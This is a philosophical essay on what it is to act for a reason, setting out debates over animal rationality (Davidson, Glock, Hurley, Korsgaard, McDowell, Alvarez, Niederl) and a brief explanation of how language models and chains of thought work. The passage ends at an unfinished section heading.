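# Having reasons without being able to evaluate them: animals, language models and the explanation of model behaviour

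## What is a reason, and what does it mean to evaluate one?

A reason, in the sense that interests philosophers of action and knowledge, is a consideration that counts in favour of doing or believing something. Dark clouds are a reason to expect rain, and an exam tomorrow is a reason to stay in tonight. People act on such reasons, and they can usually also ask whether the reasons are any good and tell someone else what they were. Some philosophers hold that only a creature able to think about reasons as reasons can have any, while others hold that an animal can act, believe and perhaps even deduce for reasons that it can neither examine nor put into words. There is now a similar disagreement about language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which produce answers through enormous computations and can also write out what look like their reasons.

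### Normative, motivating and explanatory reasons

Suppose it is raining when Anna leaves for work, and she takes an umbrella. The fact that it is raining is a *normative reason* to take one, which is philosophers' term for a fact that counts in favour of an action or a belief. It counts in favour whether or not Anna has noticed it. If she has noticed the rain and takes the umbrella because of it, the rain is also her *motivating reason*, the consideration for which she acts.

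In a variant of the case, the sky is clear, and the noise at the window comes from a neighbour hosing down his car. Anna still takes the umbrella, and her motivating reason is still that it is raining, as she mistakenly believes. But nothing favours her taking it, so her reason is a bad one, and some philosophers would say that it only seemed to be a reason.

In the broadest use of the term, recorded in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Reasons for Action*, an *explanatory reason* is anything that features in an explanation. Frost can be the explanatory reason why a pipe burst, even though pipes don't act for reasons. Anna's belief that it is raining explains why she took the umbrella. Perhaps the fact that she slept badly and is fussing over everything this morning also explains it, although she never considered her sleep when she reached for the handle. Causes like this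 explain what people do without being their reasons for doing it.

A single fact can fill all of these roles. Normative reasons also have weight. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), the fact that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, the fact that it will embarrass someone is a reason not to, and what one ought to do depends on which outweighs the other. Reasons for belief work in much the same way. *Animal rationality through higher-order reasons* (Niederl and Virányi, 2026) treats evidence for a claim as simply a normative reason to believe it.

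### Are reasons facts or states of mind?

For decades most theorists of action said that Anna's motivating reason is her belief that it is raining, rather than the rain itself. They followed Donald Davidson, who argued in 1963 that an agent's reason is a pair of mental states, a desire (to stay dry, say) and a belief about how to satisfy it. This view, called *psychologism*, is attractive because rain that Anna knows nothing about cannot move her to do anything.

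The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy nevertheless describes psychologism as a minority view today. One argument against it appeals to what people deliberate about. Anna, at the door, is thinking about the weather, not about herself. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy gives another, arguing that it must be possible to act for a good reason, so whatever moves an agent must be the sort of thing that could also favour the action. A fact about the weather favours taking an umbrella, and a mental state is not a fact, so if motivating reasons were mental states, nobody could ever act for a good reason.

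A defender of psychologism can answer that Anna's reason is the *fact that she believes* it is raining, which is at least a fact. This answer fits some cases. A man who is convinced that the security services are pursuing him may go to the doctor precisely because he is convinced of it, and then his reason is his own state of mind. But most cases are not like his.

The rival view, *factualism*, holds that reasons are facts. The garden hose case is a problem for this view because there is no rain, so the rain cannot be Anna's reason. Some factualists accept this and say that she acts on a merely apparent reason. Other philosophers say that motivating reasons are propositions, which can be true or false, and that Anna's reason is a false one. The drawback is that it sounds contradictory to say that her reason was that it was raining when it wasn't raining. Neither group thinks her reason is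 one of her own mental states.

Geert Keil doubts that this disagreement matters much, because he thinks the two theories nearly converge when read charitably. The philosopher Hans-Johann Glock had illustrated the factualist view by saying that his reason for taking an umbrella is the rain, since the rain is what makes taking it a good idea. In *Beyond Assimilationism and Differentialism*, Keil replies that nobody would answer "because it's raining" without believing it, and that people leave the belief out only because mentioning it would be redundant. He adds that Davidson himself distinguished the event of coming to believe something, which causes the action, from the content of the belief, which makes the action reasonable.

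He is right that a fact has to register with an agent before it can move her, but registering the rain takes only a belief about the rain, not a belief about that belief. This is why the dispute matters for creatures less reflective than Anna. If reasons are facts, being aware of one's reason means being aware of something like the weather, and a creature with no notion that it has a mind could manage that. Glock draws on this view in *Agency, Intelligence and Reasons in Animals* (2019) to argue that animals can act for reasons. If reasons are mental states, as psychologism holds, being aware of one's reasons means being aware of one's own mind, which is much harder. Even then, a belief might move a creature that never thought about the belief, so psychologism does not obviously make it harder to act on reasons.

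The more demanding ability is called *meta-representation*, which means representing a representation as a representation. Anna's belief that it is raining represents the weather. If she then thinks that she believes this only because of a noise, and that the noise is poor evidence, she is representing her own belief and how well the noise supports it.

Melis and Monsó (2023), in *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?*, distinguish two kinds of thought that are mixed together in that example. "I believe it's raining because of that noise" is a thought about another thought, while "That noise is a poor guide to the weather" is a thought about evidence that doesn't mention anyone's beliefs. Melis and Monsó argue that a creature might be capable of thoughts about evidence but not of thoughts about thoughts. If so, animals that have no conception of their own minds could still be capable of a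 good deal of reflection.

### The gazelle at the waterhole

The same two authors imagine a thirsty gazelle arriving at a waterhole. It looks round quickly, detects no predators, and comes to believe that it is safe to drink. Then something rustles in a nearby bush. The gazelle at once gives up its belief, comes to believe that it is not safe, and runs. One might credit the gazelle with four abilities, which are easy to confuse.

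**Being caused to move by a fact.** A sudden crack can make a gazelle's muscles contract the way a tap below the knee makes a leg kick. The noise causes the movement, whatever the animal believes or wants. Learned behaviour can be nearly as rigid. Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, describes animals conditioned to approach a place where food usually appears. They keep approaching even when this stops the food from coming. Rats do approach less once they associate the food with nausea, but information about the effects of approaching does not change their behaviour.

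**Responding to a reason** means acting or believing because of a fact that favours doing so, without thinking that the fact favours it. The gazelle in the story seems to do this. The rustle is evidence about whether the place is safe, and the gazelle's belief changes accordingly. Melis and Monsó call this unreflective responsiveness, and they say it requires sensitivity to evidence but no scrutiny of it. A gazelle that wandered off at that moment because it had drunk its fill would also have done what the rustle favoured, but it would not have been responding to the rustle.

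For Hurley, an agent's actions must also depend on how its perceptions combine with its aims, so that the same perception can lead to different actions when its aims differ. The agent must be able to make mistakes, too. An animal that tries one way of reaching food, fails, and tries another fits this description fairly well. Hurley grants that the reason must also cause the action "in the right way". Explaining what this means is notoriously difficult, but it is just as difficult for human beings as for animals.

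**Evaluating a reason as a reason.** Suppose the gazelle could consider that the wind has been rustling these bushes all afternoon, so one more rustle is hardly a sign of lions. It would then be judging whether, and how strongly, the noise supports the belief that danger is near. Melis and Monsó, following Christine Korsgaard, say this kind of reflection involves picking out the evidence as evidence and assessing it in thought. In their example, a man called Bill expects the unions to call off a rail strike because he heard on BBC radio that the employers have accepted the workers' demands. Bill can tell that this news bears on the question while the weather forecast does not, and that it makes the end of the strike much more likely. The gazelle at the waterhole could respond to the rustle as a sign of a predator without considering whether rustles are good evidence of one.

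**Stating a reason to others.** A person can state a reason without being able to evaluate it. A child can repeat that one mustn't touch the socket "because it's dangerous" with no idea of what the danger is or how the socket is involved. Still, many philosophers tie the two abilities closely together, and people often do show that they can evaluate a reason by stating it when asked, as when Bill says why he thinks the strike is off. The two seem even closer if one thinks that Bill's answer expresses a thought about his own thought, and that only language makes such thoughts possible. Whether a creature without language could weigh its evidence is partly an empirical question. Melis and Monsó propose to test it with undermining defeaters, which are evidence that one's grounds for a belief are unreliable.

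The central dispute is whether an agent can respond to a reason without evaluating it or being able to state it. When a gazelle runs from a rustle, everyone agrees that the rustle made it run, but sceptics deny that the rustle was the gazelle's *reason* for running. An example adapted from the philosopher Warren Quinn helps explain why. A man turns on a radio out of a brute disposition to do so, though he sees nothing to be said for turning it on. It seems wrong to say that he acts for a reason, and the natural diagnosis is that, to act for a reason, an agent must in some way take a consideration to favour the action.

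Philosophers disagree about what it takes to treat something as a reason. If it requires judging that the thing is a reason, then animals and small children may well be unable to do it. Some philosophers require only that the consideration *seem* to count in favour of a response, as a stick in water can look bent to someone who forms no judgement about it. Niederl and Virányi begin with a demanding definition: a subject responds reflectively only if it grasps a fact as favouring a response and responds because of that. They then interpret "grasp" as a competent attraction towards the responses that the fact favours, since hardly any human adult consciously applies the concept of favouring. This interpretation is sensible for human beings, but it makes the gazelle harder to distinguish from Bill, because the gazelle at the waterhole might look competently attracted to running away.

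### Whose reason is it?

If the gazelle has a reason, it belongs to the gazelle and not to its leg muscles or its auditory nerve. Philosophers mark this by distinguishing levels of explanation, which Melis and Monsó illustrate with someone catching a ball. Explanations at the *personal level* cite what the whole agent perceives, believes or wants. To explain why she caught the ball, one has to mention that she saw where it was and wanted to catch it. Explanations at the *sub-personal level* cite the workings of the agent's parts. Physiology can account for each of the many small adjustments of muscle and bone in the catch without mentioning balls or desires. The same twitch in the forearm could occur if she were catching an orange, or only pretending to catch something. Her beliefs and desires explain why all these movements occur together, at that time and place.

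Given this distinction, efficient behaviour does not by itself show that an animal as a whole had a reason. Starlings walk to nearby food and fly to food farther away, roughly maximising the energy they gain. Some biologists call this rational, and in one sense it is, but Melis and Monsó point out that a digestive system can also be rational on a sufficiently loose notion of efficiency.

It would be just as hasty to conclude that an agent has no reasons because we find only mechanism inside it. Any brain looks like mechanism from close enough. Hurley argues that an agent's inner workings need not mirror the structure of the thoughts they make possible. Explanations at the level of the agent, which she calls the "animal level" when the agent is not a person, serve a different purpose from explanations of those workings. She thinks that even hopelessly tangled wiring in a brain would not by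 itself threaten its owner's rationality. Her argument makes it harder to dismiss an agent's reasons on the evidence of its parts, but we would still have to show that there is an agent to have them.

### What a language model is

A language model is a neural network that produces text. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) explains how a neural network works using an imaginary credit-scoring program. The network is made of small units called neurons, each of which applies a mathematical function to a list of numbers and passes on the result. The neurons are arranged in layers, and each connection between one layer and the next has a weight, which determines how much one neuron's output counts in another's input. The designers train the program on past cases that human assessors have scored. A procedure repeatedly measures how far the program's outputs are from the human scores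 and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

In their story, the program gives a woman called Lucie a score of 550, and the bank refuses her a mortgage. She points to a neuron in the middle of the network whose output begins with 13,483 and asks what that number means. The bank replies that it means nothing by itself.

A language model works on the same principle, with text as input and output. Software first splits the input into *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and turns each into a list of numbers. From these numbers, the network computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, until the answer is complete. Developers first train the network to predict the next token in a vast body of writing, then train it further to produce answers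 that people or automatic checks rate as good. The weights normally stay fixed while the model answers a question. The activations, which are the numbers passing through the network, change from token to token, and their pattern is the model's *internal state*.

Many current models also write intermediate text, called the *chain of thought*, before they give a final answer. Given a problem about two trains, a model may write down the speeds, add them and divide the distance by the sum before it states a time. Each token of this text becomes part of the input for the tokens after it, so the written steps can affect the answer. The model's internal states also affect the answer, and much of what happens in them never appears in the text. If a user asks for an explanation only after the model has answered, the model will usually give one, but that text did not exist when the model produced the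 answer.

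## Must a creature be able to think about reasons in order to have them?

Philosophers who deny that the rustle was the gazelle's reason for running usually think that having reasons requires some ability that turns out to depend on language. Glock calls these views *lingualism*. Some arguments for lingualism start from the nature of belief or of conversation, and others from the human capacity to hesitate, so a good reply to one may not answer the rest.

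### Can a creature have beliefs without the concept of belief?

Since Davidson holds that an agent's reason always includes a belief, a creature with no beliefs would, on his theory, have no reasons for acting. In a paper of 1982 called "Rational Animals", Davidson argued that animals are in exactly this position:

1. To have a belief, a creature must have the concept of belief.
2. To have the concept of belief, it must have a language.
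3. Animals other than human beings have no language.
4. So they have no beliefs, and hence no reasons for acting.

Davidson argues that a creature needs the concept of belief in order to believe anything, even that it is raining. His example is a man who believes there is a coin in his pocket, turns the pocket out, finds nothing, and is surprised. Davidson says the man could not be surprised unless he noticed a contrast between what he believed before and what he believes now, and noticing this means having a belief about a belief. He thinks every believer must be capable of this, because a believer has to understand that it can get things wrong. He also thinks we acquire the idea of getting things wrong only by talking to other people about a world we share with them.

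But the man with the coin has both stopped believing that the coin is there and noticed that he used to believe it. A dog might go through the first change without the second. It digs where it buried a bone, finds only earth, and tries a little to the left. Its view of the garden has changed, but nothing it does requires it to think about its previous view.

Davidson can reply that such a dog is merely thwarted, not surprised in the sense he means. He may be right, but then a believer might never be surprised in that sense, so such surprise can't be used to show that every believer has the concept of belief. He would need a separate argument that a creature unable to think about its own mistakes has no beliefs. Hurley describes how an agent might learn that some action is a poor way of getting what it wants without ever understanding that its perceptions are a poor guide to how things are.

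Davidson also doubted that we can say what an animal believes. He discusses Norman Malcolm's story of a dog that chases a cat towards an oak. The cat swerves and runs up a maple, but the dog doesn't notice and stands barking up at the oak. The dog clearly seems to think the cat is in the oak. Suppose that the oak is also the oldest tree in sight and the tree the cat climbed last time. Davidson asks whether the dog thinks of it as the oak, the oldest tree or the tree the cat climbed last time. He thinks that having any belief about a tree requires many other beliefs about trees.

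One way to answer him is to look at what the animal does. Mark Okrent, who defends an Aristotelian account of reasons in *Teleology, Intentionality and Acting for Reasons*, imagines a lion eating poisoned meat. The meat is the poison, but the lion wants it as meat, and we can say so because of the role eating meat plays in a lion's life. This separates "meat" from "poison" but not "the oak" from "the oldest tree in sight", since the dog would bark in the same way in either case. Perhaps the dog's belief is coarser than any English sentence that could report it. That would make the belief hard to state, but not obviously unreal.

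### Is having a reason a matter of being able to give one?

Robert Brandom imagines a parrot trained to say "red" whenever someone shows it something red. The parrot may sort red things from other things as reliably as any person. But it doesn't understand that red things are coloured or that something red all over isn't green, and it couldn't use "it's red" to support any other claim. Brandom concludes that the parrot only reacts. In his view, judging that something is red requires being able to take part in a practice of giving and asking for reasons, where making one claim commits a person to other claims.

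Brandom extends this to action in a passage that Okrent quotes at the start of his discussion of the Kantian tradition. Brandom says that actions are performances for which it is appropriate to offer reasons, and that to offer a reason is to make an assertion. Animals without language make no assertions. So when we explain what such an animal did by citing its reasons, we are the ones making the assertions, and we treat the animal *as if* it could offer reasons itself and act on them.

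The parrot is a convincing example of a creature that says something for no reason, but it is a poor model of a hunting animal. Okrent compares a lion with an iron bar. The bar rusts whenever there is moisture in the air, and the lion responds to nothing that dependably. A hunting lion who sees a buffalo upwind may crouch in the long grass. If the buffalo is downwind and hasn't noticed her, she may circle round it, and if she is sleepy she may do nothing. Her behaviour depends on what she is after and on where she takes the buffalo to be, and she can be wrong about that. Okrent therefore thinks we can't explain her behaviour as we explain rust, by a law connecting the buffalo's position with her movements.

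Brandom could accept this description and still say that the lion has reasons only in an "as if" sense. But it's hard to say what the lion lacks apart from the ability to make assertions, and whether having reasons requires that ability is the question at issue. Pointing out that human interpreters supply the words doesn't help much either. Hurley notes that if interpretation partly reflects the interpreter, it does so as much with people as with animals, and we don't usually conclude that other people's reasons are our inventions.

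### The ability to step back

John McDowell and Christine Korsgaard focus more on what happens when a person hesitates than on conversation. In *Mind and World* (1994), McDowell argues, roughly, that to respond to a reason as a reason, a thinker must be able to step back from an inclination and ask whether anything justifies it. This requires concepts, which belong to a network of rational relations. On his view, animals have no such concepts, and their perception serves immediate biological needs. They therefore cope with an environment but don't have a world in view as we do, and they stand outside the "space of reasons". Ward (2025), in *Transformative Embodied Cognition*, similarly holds that mature human beings' grasp of what counts as a good reason for what is partly self-critical.

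McDowell's conclusion is milder than it sounds. In later work he grants that an animal fleeing from danger is responding to something that is, in an obvious sense, a reason to flee. He only denies that the animal responds to the danger *as* a reason. He isn't claiming that danger merely causes a gazelle to flee, as frost causes a pipe to burst. Melis and Monsó would describe their gazelle in almost the same words, as responding to the rustle without reflecting on it. McDowell's idea that immediate biological needs structure the whole of an animal's life is still open to dispute, since a lion that lets a buffalo pass doesn't seem to be ruled by impulse.

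Korsgaard's version of the argument covers desire as well as belief. A person who wants to do something can look at the desire and ask whether to act on it. Once she has stepped back from the desire in this way, it no longer settles the matter, and she needs a reason. Korsgaard thinks an animal doesn't see its impulse as an impulse, so it never faces that question. We might put the argument like this. To act for a reason is to endorse an impulse as giving one a reason. Nobody can endorse an impulse without being able to see it as something she might refuse. Animals can't see their impulses that way, so they don't act for reasons.

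Korsgaard accepts that animals act. As Kohler (2021) explains her view, an agent must determine its own movements, guided by some representation, such as a goal. Animals meet both conditions, whereas plants and artefacts form no conception of the world that could guide them. But Korsgaard thinks animals lack the ability to weigh different reasons and choose among them, or have it only in a much more restricted form.

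Reflective distance explains how a person can reject a reason, but it fits many cases of acting for a reason rather badly. A father sees his small daughter run towards the road and grabs her arm. The traffic is his reason, although he considers nothing before he acts. Korsgaard can say that he was capable of stepping back from his impulse, and that this capacity makes his action different in kind from a gazelle's. The capacity does affect what we can ask of him afterwards. If he had grabbed a stranger's child by mistake, he would owe the stranger an explanation. But this seems to be a point about responsibility, and it is much less clear that the traffic was his reason because he could have hesitated.

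Requiring endorsement also threatens a regress. If an agent endorses an impulse for a reason, she must endorse whatever inclined her to endorse it, and so on. But if some endorsement can occur without a further endorsement behind it, it is unclear why the gazelle's more primitive response to danger would need an endorsement. Philosophers have raised a similar regress worry about the taking condition, the claim that to infer, a thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion.

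### Glock's case for animal reasons

Glock's *Agency, Intelligence and Reasons in Animals* starts with what animals can do and examines at what point they qualify as acting for reasons. Niederl (2021) sets out the steps in *Practical Animal Reasoning*.

An animal *behaves*, in Glock's sense, when perception guides it in an activity aimed at satisfying its needs. Behaviour becomes *action* when it meets two further conditions. First, the same stimulus must be able to lead to different responses, as when a dog learns to leave strangers alone although they look and smell the same as before. Second, the animal's beliefs must be separate from its desires.

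Leopard frogs, at least as philosophers describe them, fail the latter condition. A frog snaps its tongue at any black speck in its visual field, whether or not the speck is a fly and whether or not the frog is hungry. A single state, which Ruth Millikan calls a "pushmi-pullyu" representation, both registers the speck and sets off the tongue, so the frog cannot notice a fly without wanting it. Glock concludes that pigs and chimpanzees, by contrast, do act, because a pig can know where the mud is and go there only when it wants to wallow, and chimpanzees choose different tools for ants and for termites.

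Glock argues that animals can act for reasons because they can act with intentions. An animal that acts to achieve a goal of its own acts with the intention of achieving it. On Davidson's own account, such an intention consists of a belief and a desire, and the animals Glock describes have both. The intention with which someone does something is, in a "perfectly clear and established sense", a reason for which she does it. So a pig that walks to the mud in order to bathe is acting for a reason.

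Glock is a factualist, so he takes the pig's reason to be a fact, as the pig sees it. He says that a mistaken agent acts on a merely potential fact. On this view, an animal that is aware of the facts around it is aware of its reasons, so Glock concludes that animals can act *in the light of* reasons.

Glock also thinks such animals can be rational. He considers four meanings of "rational": maximising the satisfaction of one's interests, responding to reasons, drawing inferences while avoiding inconsistency, and justifying oneself to others. He builds on responsiveness to reasons. Requiring justification would exclude animals from the start, and he sets inference aside because it too seems to presuppose language. His example of modest rationality, as Niederl reports it, is a dog that likes chasing both the cat and a tennis ball. After learning that the ball is just as much fun and that nobody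 scolds her for chasing it, she chooses the ball.

The weakest joint in all this is the step from awareness of facts to awareness of reasons. A shopkeeper may recognise the man who robbed him last year as a regular customer without recognising him as the robber. In the same way, an animal might be aware of a fact that is a reason without being aware of it as a reason. Glock foresees an objection along these lines:

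1. To act in the light of reasons, a creature must be able to reflect on them.
2. To reflect on reasons, it must think of them as reasons, which requires the concept of a reason.
3. Only a creature with language can have that concept.
4. Animals have no language.
5. So animals cannot act in the light of reasons.

He agrees that reflecting on a reason takes the concept of a reason, and that a child acquires this concept gradually by learning to answer "why?" with "because". But he denies that acting in the light of reasons requires reflecting on them. Nobody could develop the capacity to reflect on her reasons if she didn't already have some, and requiring the capacity to come before the reasons would start a regress. Okrent similarly argues that nothing could act on principles in the way Kant describes unless it could also act for reasons in the simpler, goal-directed way Aristotle describes,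 though a creature may well act in Aristotle's way without acting in Kant's.

The priority reply seems decisive against anyone who thinks that reflection comes first, but a lingualist could say that acting for reasons and reflecting on them arrive *together*. Similarly, nobody makes chess moves before learning the rules, yet people can learn the rules without having earlier moves of their own to think about. On this view, a child who can't yet reflect has reasons only in the normative sense. Drinking milk is good for a baby, and that is a reason for the baby to drink it, whether or not the baby drinks *for* that reason. Reasons like this would give the growing child plenty to reflect on.

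This answer commits the lingualist to an awkward claim about children, however. A hungry toddler climbs on a chair to reach the biscuits. Later, when she can say "because I'm hungry", she does the same thing. The lingualist has to say that she only now does it for a reason, although what she wants and how she sets about getting it have hardly changed. Keil would reply that nobody can say on which day "Little Hanjo", as he calls the young Glock, first did something for a reason, and that this doesn't mean infants and adults differ only in degree. There is no exact number of hairs at which baldness begins either, but one can still tell the bald actor Telly Savalas from the shaggy mountaineer Reinhold Messner. Keil is right about this, and it removes some of the awkwardness, but it doesn't show that the toddler isn't yet acting for a reason.

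### Reasons that don't travel

McDowell and Brandom both assume that a reason belongs to a wide network of other reasons and inferences. Hurley attacks this assumption in an argument first published as *Animal Action in the Space of Reasons* (2003). Suppose a monkey has seen that A dominates B and that B dominates C. It has never seen A and C together, but it treats A as dominant over C and uses this information sensibly in pursuing various goals. Yet if tree A has more fruit than tree B, and B has more than C, the monkey may be unable to work out that A has more than C. Evolution might have equipped it to draw such conclusions only about rank, where they were most useful.

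Hurley presents this only as a possibility. She argues that such a monkey could have reasons in social life without the general concepts it would need to apply the same reasoning to fruit. She calls these limited areas of competence "islands of practical rationality". She thinks her opponents switch between a thin sense of "having reasons", which requires an agent with its own perspective, and a rich sense, which also requires concepts the agent can use anywhere.

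Hurley still asks for more than useful behaviour. One requirement, which she calls *holism*, is that an animal's actions depend on its perceptions and aims together. Real animals sometimes meet this requirement in some situations but not others. She describes experiments in which rats press a lever for food and press less once pressing no longer produces it. But rats that have learnt to associate sugar with nausea, and so approach it less, still go on pressing the lever for it, and cut down only after they have come across the sugar again.

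Hurley takes this to show that flexibility comes in kinds and degrees, though a sceptic may take it as evidence that the rat contains two mechanisms and no agent who knows that sugar is now bad. Human flexibility is uneven too. Hurley mentions the claim that people detect violations of a rule far more reliably when breaking the rule means cheating on a social contract than when a formally identical case involves no cheating. If such unevenness doesn't stop people from having reasons, unevenness alone can't show that rats lack them.

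The other requirement is that the agent can make mistakes. A thermostat shows why holism isn't sufficient. It combines means and ends in a very simple way, producing different outputs in different conditions to reach the same target temperature. But if it lets the room get too hot, its dispositions alone don't settle whether it has failed to reach one target or succeeded in reaching another. For an animal, Hurley thinks the answer comes partly from outside, because evolution has given its capacities functions. What the animal does can therefore differ from what it is supposed to do. Having a function isn't enough, since a thermostat has one too, from its maker, so Hurley also requires a complex and flexible system of control.

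Hurley admits that she has no conclusive argument that this is enough. Saul Kripke raised the same difficulty for human beings, asking what makes it true that someone is following one rule badly rather than a slightly different rule well. A person who draws the conclusion about rank but not the one about fruit might be misapplying a general rule, or correctly applying a rule that covers only social life. Saying that she has concepts doesn't settle the matter, because the same question arises about her concepts. Hurley's argument is one of parity, and it works because if the possibility of mistakes is a problem for animals, it's a problem for everyone. Okrent's suggestion is easier to apply. He asks whether an animal responds to its mistaken actions as mistakes, by correcting them, and he thinks lions do and wasps do not.

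### Must the fact seem to favour anything?

Maria Alvarez, a leading defender of the view that reasons are facts, criticised Glock in an essay published in 2022. She can accept his account of what reasons are and still deny that animals act for them. Pfisterer, Rathgeb and Schmidt summarise two of her objections in *Wittgenstein and Beyond*, the collection that includes her essay. The first is that the behaviour Glock describes can be explained without crediting animals with awareness of facts, that is, awareness *that* something is the case. The second is that Glock underestimates how complex an animal's capacities would have to be for his explanation to be true.

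The former objection rests on a distinction between perceiving things and perceiving facts. A gazelle can hear a rustle, but it may not hear *that something rustled in the bush*. Keil quotes with approval Davidson's remark that seeing sights and hearing sounds doesn't require propositional thought, whereas perceiving how things are does, and that this ability develops along with language. If Davidson is right, an animal could react cleverly to everything around it without being aware of any facts.

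For Alvarez, even awareness of facts isn't enough. According to Niederl and Virányi, who quote her essay, she requires an agent to be capable of "some sort of normative or axiological thinking", or thinking about what is right or good. An agent can respond to a fact without taking it to favour anything. Suppose a man sees his neighbour on the train yawn, and yawns too. He was aware of the neighbour's yawn, and it explains his own, but he didn't take it to count in favour of yawning. Glock can fairly reply to this case that the man wasn't trying to achieve anything, whereas a fleeing gazelle presumably is. But Alvarez would require more than an aim. The gazelle would also have to treat the rustle as something that makes running a good idea.

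Niederl and Virányi divide her challenge into whether animals can grasp that one thing favours another and when their behaviour would justify saying that they can. The division is useful because animals might have the ability even if their behaviour didn't give us enough evidence of it. A gazelle that simply runs at a rustle will run just as fast as one that runs because the rustle seems to favour running. This is why experiments in which animals might show that they weigh their evidence have become so important.

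Keil sets a still higher standard. He says that facts obtain and beliefs are held, but "reasons only come into existence by being adopted as reasons". He regards reasons as answers to why-questions, and he thinks we understand them best by looking at the practice of giving them. In his view, animals take no part in this practice and cannot represent a belief of theirs, if they have any, as speaking for or against an action. People can evaluate an animal's behaviour in the light of the facts, but he thinks that light is "in the eye of the beholder".

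Keil's claim that having a reason requires adopting a fact as one can't be right about normative reasons, because the rain gives Anna a reason to take an umbrella even before she has looked out of the window. The claim is more plausible about motivating reasons, but we need to know what "adopting" means. If it means being able to offer the fact when someone asks why, Keil's position is close to Brandom's and faces the same difficulties. If it means letting the fact guide one's pursuit of a goal, the lion in the grass has adopted the buffalo's position as a reason for crouching. Keil thinks Glock is committed to the first, stricter reading, since Glock once wrote that what counts is an agent's capacity, "for instance, the ability to justify her beliefs and actions". But Glock gave justification only as an example of that capacity, so the quotation is weak evidence that he thinks it is required.

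Martin Niederl has tried two ways of answering these critics. *Why did the chicken really cross the road?* sketches the more cautious one. It accepts that a consideration must appear to the agent to favour the action, and that the agent must act in the light of it, but argues that neither condition is as demanding as it sounds. Critics think that appreciating what favours what requires sentence-like thoughts, because facts have the structure of sentences. Niederl replies that reasons might instead be states of affairs, which are coarser. A thirsty animal could be aware of the water's being over there without having a thought that divides into a subject and a predicate. He also finds that existing analyses of acting in the light of a reason require only that the reason explain the action as the agent's own reason. An animal that acts on what seems to favour its action would meet that requirement.

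The question is then whether things do seem to animals to favour actions. Niederl appeals to Melis and Monsó, who hold that some animals respond even to evidence that their grounds for a belief are unreliable. But Niederl and Virányi have since criticised the experiments that Melis and Monsó cite, arguing that simpler kinds of learning would explain the results equally well. Niederl's reply still shows that Alvarez's conditions don't rule animals out in principle, but for now it gives us little reason to think that any animal meets them.

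Niederl's bolder answer, in the 2021 paper, is that animals can think of reasons as reasons. He uses Glock's own account of concepts, on which a creature has a concept if it can deliberately sort things while solving a problem. In his example, a chimpanzee called Ruth picks the right tool for termites. Niederl says that the termites make the tool look good to her, and that she regards them as doing so. If another chimpanzee were puzzled by her choice, Ruth could point to the termites. Niederl calls this "because"-behaviour, a response to a "why" problem, and holds that she would even be justifying herself in a minimal way.

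Ruth's choice shows that the termites matter to her. But on Glock's account, having the concept of a *reason* would involve sorting considerations into those that favour a choice and those that don't, and picking the right tool doesn't amount to that. The pointing would be better evidence, but it is Niederl's hypothetical example, and he accepts that whether animals do such things is an empirical question.

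Niederl also considers the objection that Ruth couldn't understand reasons without understanding intentions, and answers it with an experiment on pigs by Held and colleagues. The researchers let a subordinate pig, but not a dominant one, find out where they had put food. When both went foraging, the dominant pig soon gave up its own search and followed the other. Niederl thinks it must have realised that its companion knew where the food was and wanted to get there. That may be right, but it might only have learnt that a pig walking briskly in a straight line tends to find food. Even if the dominant pig did understand what the other wanted, this doesn't show that it understood that one thing can count in favour of another.

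### Tools, imagination and a sense of self

All these authors treat self-consciousness as a requirement that animals must either meet or be shown not to need. Hegarty (2025) takes an intermediate position in *Practically Rational Animals*, arguing that *if* animals solve practical problems by individual innovation, they are probably self-conscious, though without a concept of self.

Hegarty's main examples are birds that bend material into hooks to use as tools. To invent a hook, a bird has to represent something that doesn't exist yet and combine this with its goal. In many cases of clever animal behaviour, evolution or social learning has already done the combining. A spider needn't work out that webs catch flies, because natural selection favoured spiders that built webs. An animal that invents something on its own has to combine the representations itself. Hegarty argues that the best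 explanation of how it does so includes a *non-conceptual self-representation*, a way of representing itself that doesn't require the general idea of a self.

Hegarty thinks that a bird's plan must present the bending as something for the bird itself to do. He compares this to the role of the word "I" in human action, though in the bird it takes some more basic form. In an example by the philosopher John Perry, a shopper follows a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the customer with the torn bag. He believes all along that *someone* is making a mess, but he stops and sees to his own bag only when he realises "*I* am making a mess".

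The claim is conditional, so how much it matters depends on whether any animals innovate in this sense. If birds of some species habitually bend twigs in the wild, natural selection may explain their behaviour, as it does the spider's. In a follow-up paper, *Cocka-Tooling Around* (2026), Hegarty argues that Goffin's cockatoos do arrive at new solutions in thought, and he draws on work about the role of the body in imagination to explain how.

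The cockatoo may not need to represent *itself*, however. Perry's shopper needs the thought "I" because other customers might be making the mess. A bird that only ever imagines moving its own beak might not need to represent whose beak it is. And even if Hegarty is right, a bird could represent itself bending a wire without any sense that something counts in favour of bending it. So his argument, if it succeeds, links reasoning to self-consciousness, as the Kantians want, but not to the normative thinking Alvarez asks for.

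### Which disagreements are about the word "reason"?

One way to test whether this dispute is only about the word "reason" is to restate it without the word and see whether any disagreement remains. *Animal Agency* treats "agency" similarly, arguing that animals that hunt, build dams and store food are surely doing things, and so have agency unless the term is used in an unusually demanding sense.

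This treatment removes much of the disagreement between Glock and McDowell. They agree that the gazelle runs because of the danger, that the danger makes running sensible, and that the gazelle can't ask itself whether it does. Glock calls this acting for a reason, while McDowell reserves the phrase for creatures that can ask that question. Korsgaard can also accept that the gazelle's own representation of the world guides its action. Hurley says that part of her position is a matter of notation. She says that animals without conceptual abilities can have reasons, but she would be equally happy to say that they have rudimentary concepts and lack only *full* conceptual abilities.

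Keil's complaint is also partly about words, since he accuses Glock of misusing the phrase "acting for a reason". He jokes that one could prove in the same way that his car's navigation system knows things, by dropping the requirement that knowledge involve justified true beliefs. But wording can mislead. If we say without qualification that a gazelle had a reason for running, a listener may well assume that it could have reconsidered. That is a good argument for specifying which sense one means, but not for accepting only the demanding sense as correct.

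Changing the vocabulary would not settle the disagreement with Davidson. If he is right, Malcolm's dog has no belief about where the cat is, and Glock's argument fails at its first step, which assumes that animals have beliefs separate from their desires. Hegarty's claim is also about what is in the bird's mind, whatever we call a reason. Alvarez and Glock mean the same thing by "reason" but disagree about whether a gazelle is aware of facts at all and whether a noise in a bush can make running seem like a good idea to it.

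## What makes a step an inference rather than one event causing another?

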